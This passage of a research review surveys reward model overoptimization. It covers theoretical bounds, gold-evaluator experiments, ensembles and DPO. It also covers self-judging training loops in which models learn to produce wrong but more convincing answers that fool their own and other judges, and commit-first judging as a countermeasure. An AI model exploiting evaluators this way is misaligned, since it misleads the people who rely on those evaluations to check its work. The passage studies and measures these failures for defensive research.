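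For example, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for its variability, is 0.001. The first quantity is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about the designer's preferences. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

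These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs by a single character. Under real preferences, similar outcomes have related values. A language model judge that has learned to penalize invented surveys, for example, will penalize many it has never seen. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that the number of bits required remains huge, on the assumption that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach them all. But reaching some member of a large group should usually be much easier than reaching one exact member, which would reduce the number of bits required.

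The result also matters little for a model that writes single answers, because the theorem is about agents whose actions have long and uncertain consequences. If the outcome is just the text, the policy can produce any outcome, so a is 1 and the minimum is only a few bits.

The same paper has a positive result for limited optimization, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However few bits are available, some proxy combined with some positive amount of optimization pressure does better than no optimization. Pressure here means how strongly behaviour is tilted away from the best uninformed behaviour, so a KL penalty sets it. The theorem requires only that some equally good uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of pressure.

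Slight selection pressure can help because, as the reference policy begins to tilt toward higher proxy scores, average true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score under that policy. If an evaluator's scores correlate positively with true value on the reference policy's outputs, a slight tilt therefore raises average true value, even if strong optimization against the evaluator would be disastrous.

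### The price of a guarantee

Limits on selection restrict good outputs as much as bad ones. If the reference policy produces an excellent answer once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns it at most once in 15,625 runs. The factor-n bound depends only on how often the reference policy produces an output, not on how good the output is. In the moral case, a limit strict enough to exclude rare clever mistakes will usually also exclude a rare answer that people would prefer on ideal reflection.

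Other methods have different drawbacks. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thought a language-model quantilizer would be easy to build but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people, and their cautious imitator sometimes stops to ask for help. Bounding the score removes heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In Huang and colleagues' method, a stronger penalty reduces exploitation but also moves the policy away from the best outputs.

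Hedging and envelope sampling can recover some of the lost performance, because they use true scores to find where the evaluator is reliable. A developer can get such scores from an answer key for mathematics or from an expert for clinical notes, but nobody can supply them when the target is approval on ideal reflection.

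## Experiments that increase selection pressure on a learned reward model

Finding the point at which true value starts to fall takes very many measurements, because single results are noisy and the effects can be small. Paying people for that many measurements costs too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Several other groups have since reused this design.

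### The gold-evaluator design

An experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. The reference policy writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. A gold evaluator scores both answers and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model trains on these comparisons to predict which answer the gold evaluator prefers. Its output is the proxy score.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimizes the policy against the proxy score.
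5. The gold evaluator scores the optimized policy's answers. These scores have no influence on the optimization.

The reward model's errors are then its disagreements with the gold evaluator, and researchers can measure them at every stage just by running a model.

Gao and colleagues built all their models from GPT-3 and used a wide range of everyday instructions as prompts. The gold evaluator labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. They measured gold scores in standard deviations from the average score of the reference policy's answers, which they set to 0.

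One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the reward model 12 million. Best-of-n selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
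| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but larger searches replaced it with wrong answers that the reward model scored higher. The gold score changes erratically like this on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy in nats. For best-of-n they found

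R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d).

α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and between reward models, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying out curves, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

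The gold score for best-of-n peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the KL is α²/4β² and the gold score is α²/4β. If the score had kept rising at its initial slope, it would be twice as high at that distance.

Gao and colleagues published the coefficients as a graph, so this example uses round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 scores 0.99 and best-of-64 scores 1.15. At 60,000 samples, the score has fallen only to 1.16. The formula predicts that selection becomes worse than no selection past d = 5, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to get there. With these coefficients, using too many samples mostly wastes computation.

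For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β by a tenth, to 0.36, moves the peak to 35 nats and raises the score there to 2.1.

The peak in the true objective varied with the task and the reward model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same proxy score, reinforcement learning initially has a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but later reaches a higher peak gold score.

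### Why the gold score falls

Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality cannot make the gold score fall, so the reward models must have had other errors too. Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to noise, and β mostly to answers that differ from those on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments with the same prompts, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

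*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a best-of-n experiment in which the gold score hardly dropped as KL increased, and interprets this as a sign that noise was the main source of error. Another experiment in the paper used a different gold evaluator, so the shape of the gold-score curve may depend on the kind of difference between the gold evaluator and the reward model, as well as its size.

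### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model and only β changed, so a larger reward model delayed the decline in gold score but did not make the policy improve faster at first.

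Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that overoptimization persisted at every reward model size, including the largest, which had more than twice as many parameters as the policy. Making the reward model larger than the policy therefore delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it, although size is a poor guide to how well a reward model separates good answers from bad ones.

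More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

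Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal prediction error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that error through model size or training data, but found only weak evidence. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* concludes that accuracy alone does not always show how much overoptimization a reward model will allow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that the best evaluator for a short training run may not be the best for a long one. A perfectly accurate reward model that gave nearly the same score to everything the policy wrote produced slower improvement than less accurate models with more widely spread scores. With long enough training on an inaccurate reward model, though, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

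Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, which suggests that a more capable policy does not necessarily find a reward model's errors sooner.

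Both policies in that comparison were at least a hundred times the size of the reward model. A second comparison, more relevant to equal capability, used a reward model with 3 billion parameters, larger than one policy and half the size of the other, and gave similar results. If exploitation began when a policy outgrew its evaluator, the two policies should have behaved differently. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues called this evidence very preliminary in a forum post about the work. They also doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that are.

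### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

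At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the penalized policies had a larger gap between the two. A reader of the forum post found this surprising. Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they guessed that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps add exploitation. They also said that the finding was sensitive to the training settings and that they trusted it less than their other results.

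Later experiments also found that a strong KL penalty can lower the gold score. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often. With a single 44-million-parameter reward model trained on these noisy labels, a penalty strong enough to stop overoptimization also greatly reduced the final gold score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which applies the design to language-model judges, obtained its highest gold rating with the weakest of five penalties.

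These results are consistent with the theory of KL penalties, which guarantees little about true value when errors are large. In these experiments, a developer who could measure the gold score could have done about as well without the penalty by stopping training at the right moment. The penalty is more useful to a developer who cannot measure the gold score, because it keeps training from drifting indefinitely, but that developer has no way to choose the penalty's strength.

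### Several reward models and several rounds

Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to test ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores or, in another version, by the average minus a penalty that grew with the disagreement among the five.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither of the two cautious methods showed any overoptimization. Their final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. A plain average still overoptimized with noisy labels, because one very high score can outweigh four sensible ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong as the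 one required with a single reward model prevented it without noticeably reducing performance.

The five reward models were equally capable, so the improvement cannot have come from a more capable evaluator. It shows that many of the errors search had exploited were specific to one training run and would not recur in another run on the same data. Search can still exploit errors that all five models share. For instance, if invented surveys are never penalized in the training data, all five may overrate them.

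Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining over k rounds thus adds βd ln k to the gold score, and the peak becomes k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such rounds and found that the most robust procedure was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from its original version each time. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores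 than those with 70 million. Both the formula and the experiment rely on a gold evaluator that correctly labels whatever the policy has begun to write, which developers lack for moral questions.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express an answer's score as ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] times the strength of the KL penalty, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Comparing two answers cancels the constant, so DPO can adjust the policy directly until the scores implied by the policy's probabilities agree with the recorded preferences.

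In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons, with seven penalty strengths. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold score.

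With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the general form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results do not favour either of Gao's formulas.

These methods never use an evaluator to score new answers, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that many different policies can fit the same recorded preferences. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy finds the first two equally likely, and the data compare those two twice, with each preferred once. A policy that gives the first two answers 50 per cent each fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives them 0.1 per cent each and gives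 99.8 per cent to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the hump, so the models were exploiting other features too. With DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a policy's implied scores on recorded preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

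In this method, one network is both the policy and the source of the scores, so the two are matched exactly, and overoptimization still occurs. This is only indirect evidence about an equally capable judge, because the method has no step in which a model reads and assesses a finished answer.

### How much pressure the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by asking how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, however a developer uses them.

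Their model has a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a valid answer with probability p. The developer has the results of M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats, on average, from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

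σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof obtains one limit from the KL and another from the data, and the smaller of the two applies.

Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response varies like a normal variable with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality relating averages to KL, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives the KL limit, σ√(2K).

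The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The developer has learned nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. On a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are valid answers. Even a developer who knew their exact rewards could at best pick the highest, and the highest of 2pM normal draws averages at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

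Under this bound, more selection pressure stops helping once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, 2pM is 6,000, so the limit is 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 samples. The gain is then at most 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 2.3 nats, allowing ten times as many samples, but would raise the maximum gain by only 0.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure in which the developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to rank them. As M grows, its gain comes within a factor of √2 of the bound. This holds even with noisy labels, because a response that wins most of its comparisons is probably good even if some results are wrong. At the values above, however, the gain is further from the bound. The procedure ranks 774 responses, but only about 8 are valid answers to any one prompt, so it gains about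 1.4σ and cannot use more than about 2 nats of selection pressure. The theory therefore describes how the supportable pressure grows with data better than it predicts where to stop.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts. They used a fixed policy with 4 billion parameters to generate 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same answers to approximate the tilted policy.

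The theory predicts that this peak grows linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model with best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Across all three reward model sizes and both methods, the line in √(ln M) explained between 97.0 and 99.2 per cent of the variation when the labels were clean. When noise changed a third of the labels, which Aouad and colleagues tested only on the two smaller reward models, it explained between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent.

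The evidence that returns diminish sharply is very good, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. The predicted square-root form explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, but a line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent and fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model size with noisy labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because each fit uses only ten reward models, and √(ln M) is almost a linear function of ln M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger sizes with clean labels.

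The theory also assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. A reward model that learned this way would have gained nothing from its training in the experiment, because all the test answers were new. Real reward models generalize from similar answers and from what they learned before seeing any comparisons. A language model that already knows a great deal about what people value could beat the bound, because the bound includes only information from the M comparisons.

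The theory also does not explain why true reward falls. In its construction, each response's proxy score is the best possible estimate of its true reward given the data. Optimizing such a score can stop improving true reward, but does not reduce it on average. True reward can fall on average only if the reward model's scores differ from these best estimates.

### Limits of a gold evaluator

In several of these experiments, the policy and the reward model were about the same size. Both had 1.2 billion parameters in Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty and 4 billion in one of Aouad and colleagues' settings. Coste and colleagues paired 1.4 billion with 1.3 billion, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) used 7 billion for both. None of these studies matched the two models to test whether equal size protects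 the evaluator, or matched them by how well they could do the task. A model that can write a good answer may still become a poor reward model if it trains on too few comparisons.

In every experiment, the gold evaluator was larger than the reward model, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters. More importantly, its scores are treated as the truth, so a reward model can match it but not surpass it. If a reward model copied the gold evaluator perfectly, such an experiment would measure no exploitation, even if search was exploiting errors the two shared. Some of the improvement with size and data may therefore come from better imitation of the gold evaluator rather than better judgment. Gao and colleagues note that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not carry over to real training.

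In the riddle, the gold evaluator gave the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so by the experiment's own measure the search of 30,000 samples ended with a better answer than the search of ten. But a person would say that it had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and they think this mismatch may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. When the target is approval on ideal reflection, it is the only mismatch that matters, and a stronger model used as the gold evaluator could make the same mistakes as the judge.

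## Experiments that train a model against its own judgments

Several experiments use the same model as policy and judge, the closest possible match between the two, and check the results against an answer key. This avoids the problem of a gold evaluator that shares the judge's mistakes. The policy and judge have the same size and knowledge, though effort may differ between the two roles.

### Essays that a model grades and revises

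*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that involved no training. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay. Each of 23 essays went through five rounds, and then people with a background in the humanities graded every version by the same rubric.

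The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge still scored the essays too highly, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores were close to the human ones. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of past drafts. The model was equally capable in all these cases, so much of the inflation must have come from the shared history. Pan and colleagues suspect that this history led the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles.

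### A training loop with a hidden answer key

The most detailed study of training is Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Its main experiment used grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each iteration had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model reads each answer and its working, without an answer key, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
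3. For each problem, an accepted answer is paired with a rejected one.
4. DPO makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

A run lasted two iterations, so the model scored only 1,024 of its own answers. Afterwards, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new problems against an answer key. The judge had no access to the key, and the key did not influence training.

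Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a short, fixed answer format. The policy solved 20.9 per cent of the test problems before training and 20.2 per cent afterwards, averaged over three runs. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent. In runs of five iterations, checked on 128 problems, the judge also accepted about 90 per cent of answers and accuracy barely changed.

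This is exploitation without overoptimization, because the answers stayed about as good as before while the score became a much poorer measure of their quality. The judge's verdicts caused the score inflation, not the training algorithm. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

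### Accepted right and accepted wrong answers

The judge's pass rate combines the right answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts. If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate, then

pass rate = a t + (1 − a) f.

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

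Before any training, 72 per cent of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. The pass rate exceeded accuracy by 0.51 at the start and by 0.74 at the end, so about 70 per cent of the final gap came from the judge's original weakness and the rest from optimization.

The judge already accepted nearly every right answer, so its pass rate could rise substantially only if accuracy improved or the judge accepted more wrong answers. Accuracy did not improve. In the run with the smallest change, the false-positive rate rose from 65.1 to 90.6 per cent, and discrimination fell from 31 percentage points to 6.

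Subtracting a from the pass rate gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) f − a (1 − t).

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − a. This limit applies to any judge, and the experiments show how close training came to it.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
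| 8B, mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

When the policy could reason before answering, the gap was small mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers, though the judge still accepted 54 per cent of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the policy got right.

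A small gap therefore does not show that a judge is robust. On moral questions, a policy that already gives answers people would approve of on ideal reflection leaves little opportunity to exploit even a poor judge. The danger is greatest on questions the policy usually gets wrong, and a developer cannot tell which those are without an answer key.

Making both roles larger together did not remove the problem. In models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy without reasoning ranged from 0.18 to 0.42, and the gap after training ranged from 0.53 to 0.64.

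### Errors that also convince other judges

Training changes the model both as answerer and as judge, so a rising pass rate could simply mean that the judge had become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8-billion one, so the answers had become more convincing. After training, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so padding does not explain the effect.

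Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 48 to 57 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76 to 92 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57 to 77 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Because the effect transferred to these judges, the flaw was not peculiar to one model.

Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree helped little. This panel accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards, averaged over three runs. In the run with the smallest change, it accepted 55 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for its strictest member alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47 per cent.

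Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. An answer plausible enough to convince each judge separately will then convince them all. The same holds for majority votes and for any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. Real judges don't all respond to one shared measure of plausibility, and their verdicts on wrong answers had moderate correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. But even this much overlap was enough for training to make wrong answers more convincing. When the panel's unanimous verdict was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a fourth judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

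Coste and colleagues had much better results with ensembles of reward models, because many of those models' errors were specific to one training run. Zhou's judges came from different developers but shared a weakness, which cannot be detected by checking whether the judges agree.

### Best-of-n on programming problems

The same inflation appeared when the model was not trained and could reason freely. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them, while hidden tests determined which ones worked. The judge's pass rate exceeded the real success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 58.8 points with best-of-16 (95 per cent confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9). Real success rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

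Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats. This small amount of selection was enough because the judge often made errors, accepting 44.5 per cent of wrong programs in a separate check. Extra samples therefore gave it more chances to accept a wrong program on problems the model could not solve.

The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs, its pass rate under best-of-16 was 0.11 below the real success rate with strict instructions and 0.72 above it with lenient ones. With strict instructions, the judge avoided exploitation mostly by rejecting nearly everything, including about 90 per cent of the working programs. In a smaller test, Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers to 30 competition mathematics problems. The gap between its pass rate and the real success rate under best-of-16 was 0.348, although nearly a third of the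 answers contained no readable final result.

### Runs without inflation

Training a model against its own verdicts does not always inflate the pass rate. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both the trained model and the judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two, the pass rate fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points, and neither drop was statistically significant.

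In all three inflated runs, the judge's false-positive rate also rose from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent, and the answers became longer, with the share hitting the length limit rising from 14 per cent to over 40 per cent. The Qwen model's accepted errors had become shorter, so the two families' convincing mistakes differed in style.

Whether a short run finds an exploit evidently depends on chance, perhaps because DPO learns only from the pairs that happen to be sampled. Five runs are too few to estimate how often exploits appear, and the two clean runs might have shown inflation if training had continued past two iterations. In those two runs, the judge's pass rate ended 37 and 40 percentage points above accuracy, but nearly all of that gap existed before training.

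Llama-3.1-8B also showed less inflation than Qwen when trained on its own verdicts. At the start, it accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers, compared with 65 per cent for Qwen3-4B. To rank settings by risk before training, Zhou multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. This product is the first term in the formula for the gap, and the estimated risk falls if the judge is stricter or the policy more accurate.

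### Committing to an answer first

A simple change to the judging procedure removed almost all the exploitation in mathematics. A judge told to work out the answer itself, and to reject when uncertain, still had a false-positive rate of 71.9 per cent after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent, or about one answer in a check of 128 problems, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had solved the problem gave about the same rate on all 1,319 test problems, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of right answers.

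A judge that reaches its answer without being influenced by the policy's can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7 per cent. The false-positive rate was 71.9 per cent, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

The method also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers before or after training. Its reliable verdicts prevented false gains, but accuracy barely changed.

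Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the policy's answer, but the amount of reasoning the judge does probably matters too. The same model solved 21 per cent of the problems as a policy without reasoning and 93 per cent as a judge that worked them out. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems itself was Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas the judge that scored a visible answer had 256 tokens. Having the judge commit to its own answer first works well here because the judge is far better at the task than the policy when it works out the problem.

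The programming experiment comes closer to equal ability, because the policy could reason. Committing first made the 1.7-billion-parameter model a slightly worse judge of its own programs, and the gap under best-of-16 grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of the model's own solutions were wrong. When an 8-billion-parameter model judged the same programs, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

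More capable models show the same dependence. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The search kept the two best of every eight programs as the starting point for the next eight and ran for 12 rounds. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from a visible set of tests.

One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests, and the judge cited the faulty line in one of these programs as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

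In another task, interpreting written durations, the judge's own solution was wrong. When the judge committed to that solution first, the number of high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run ended with programs that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution. The search had begun to reproduce the judge's mistake instead of exploiting how the judge read other programs.

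In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar condition without any optimization. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, giving judges their own answers as a reference improved the verdicts only of those that answered more than half the questions correctly.

### Frontier models and their own mistakes

When the same model writes and judges answers, a stronger model is a better judge, but its mistakes are also harder to spot. Zhang (2026) studied programs that pass a task's few standard tests but fail a more thorough set in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Frontier models read these programs without running them and tried to tell them apart from programs that passed both sets. On programs written by models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-5.6 had an AUC of about 0.96, DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 0.79.

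DeepSeek's AUC on its own programs was only 0.617, and MiMo's was 0.639, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the improvement over guessing may have come from recognizing which tasks tend to produce mistakes rather than from finding the mistake in a particular program.

To test whether these low figures arise because models are especially bad at spotting their own errors, Zhang had DeepSeek and MiMo judge each other's programs. All four combinations of judge and author had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.64, so each judge did about as badly on the other's mistakes as on its own. On DeepSeek's programs, the difference in AUC between the two judges was −0.025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.090 to 0.040. This does not rule out some special difficulty with one's own errors, but the results are easier to explain if capable models make mistakes that any judge of similar ability finds hard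 to spot.

This evidence covers two models and one set of programming tasks, and nobody had optimized the programs against the judges. It is still directly relevant to cases where the judge and the model being judged are equally capable. Judges that detected a much weaker model's errors well had little ability to distinguish errors from correct work when the model was at their own level, even without optimization against them.

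Zhang's main experiment suggests that exploitation does not always keep growing. Zhang trained small models for 400 steps with the standard tests as their reward, so the evaluator was a fixed program that always accepted the same wrong solutions. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not rise in any of the three model families, including two that Zhang trained for 800 steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the family Zhang examined most closely, training on the weaker tests lowered accuracy on new tasks by at most 0.75 percentage points (95 per cent bound).

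### Questions with no answer to match

Committing first works only if the judge can check whether two answers match. In the moral case, a judge could commit to a verdict, such as that the doctor may not lie, and accept only answers that reach it. An answer with a better verdict would then fail, and best-of-n could improve only the wording of the judge's initial view. If the same model is both judge and policy, it is likely to make the same moral mistakes in both roles, so a match would be weak evidence that the verdict is right.

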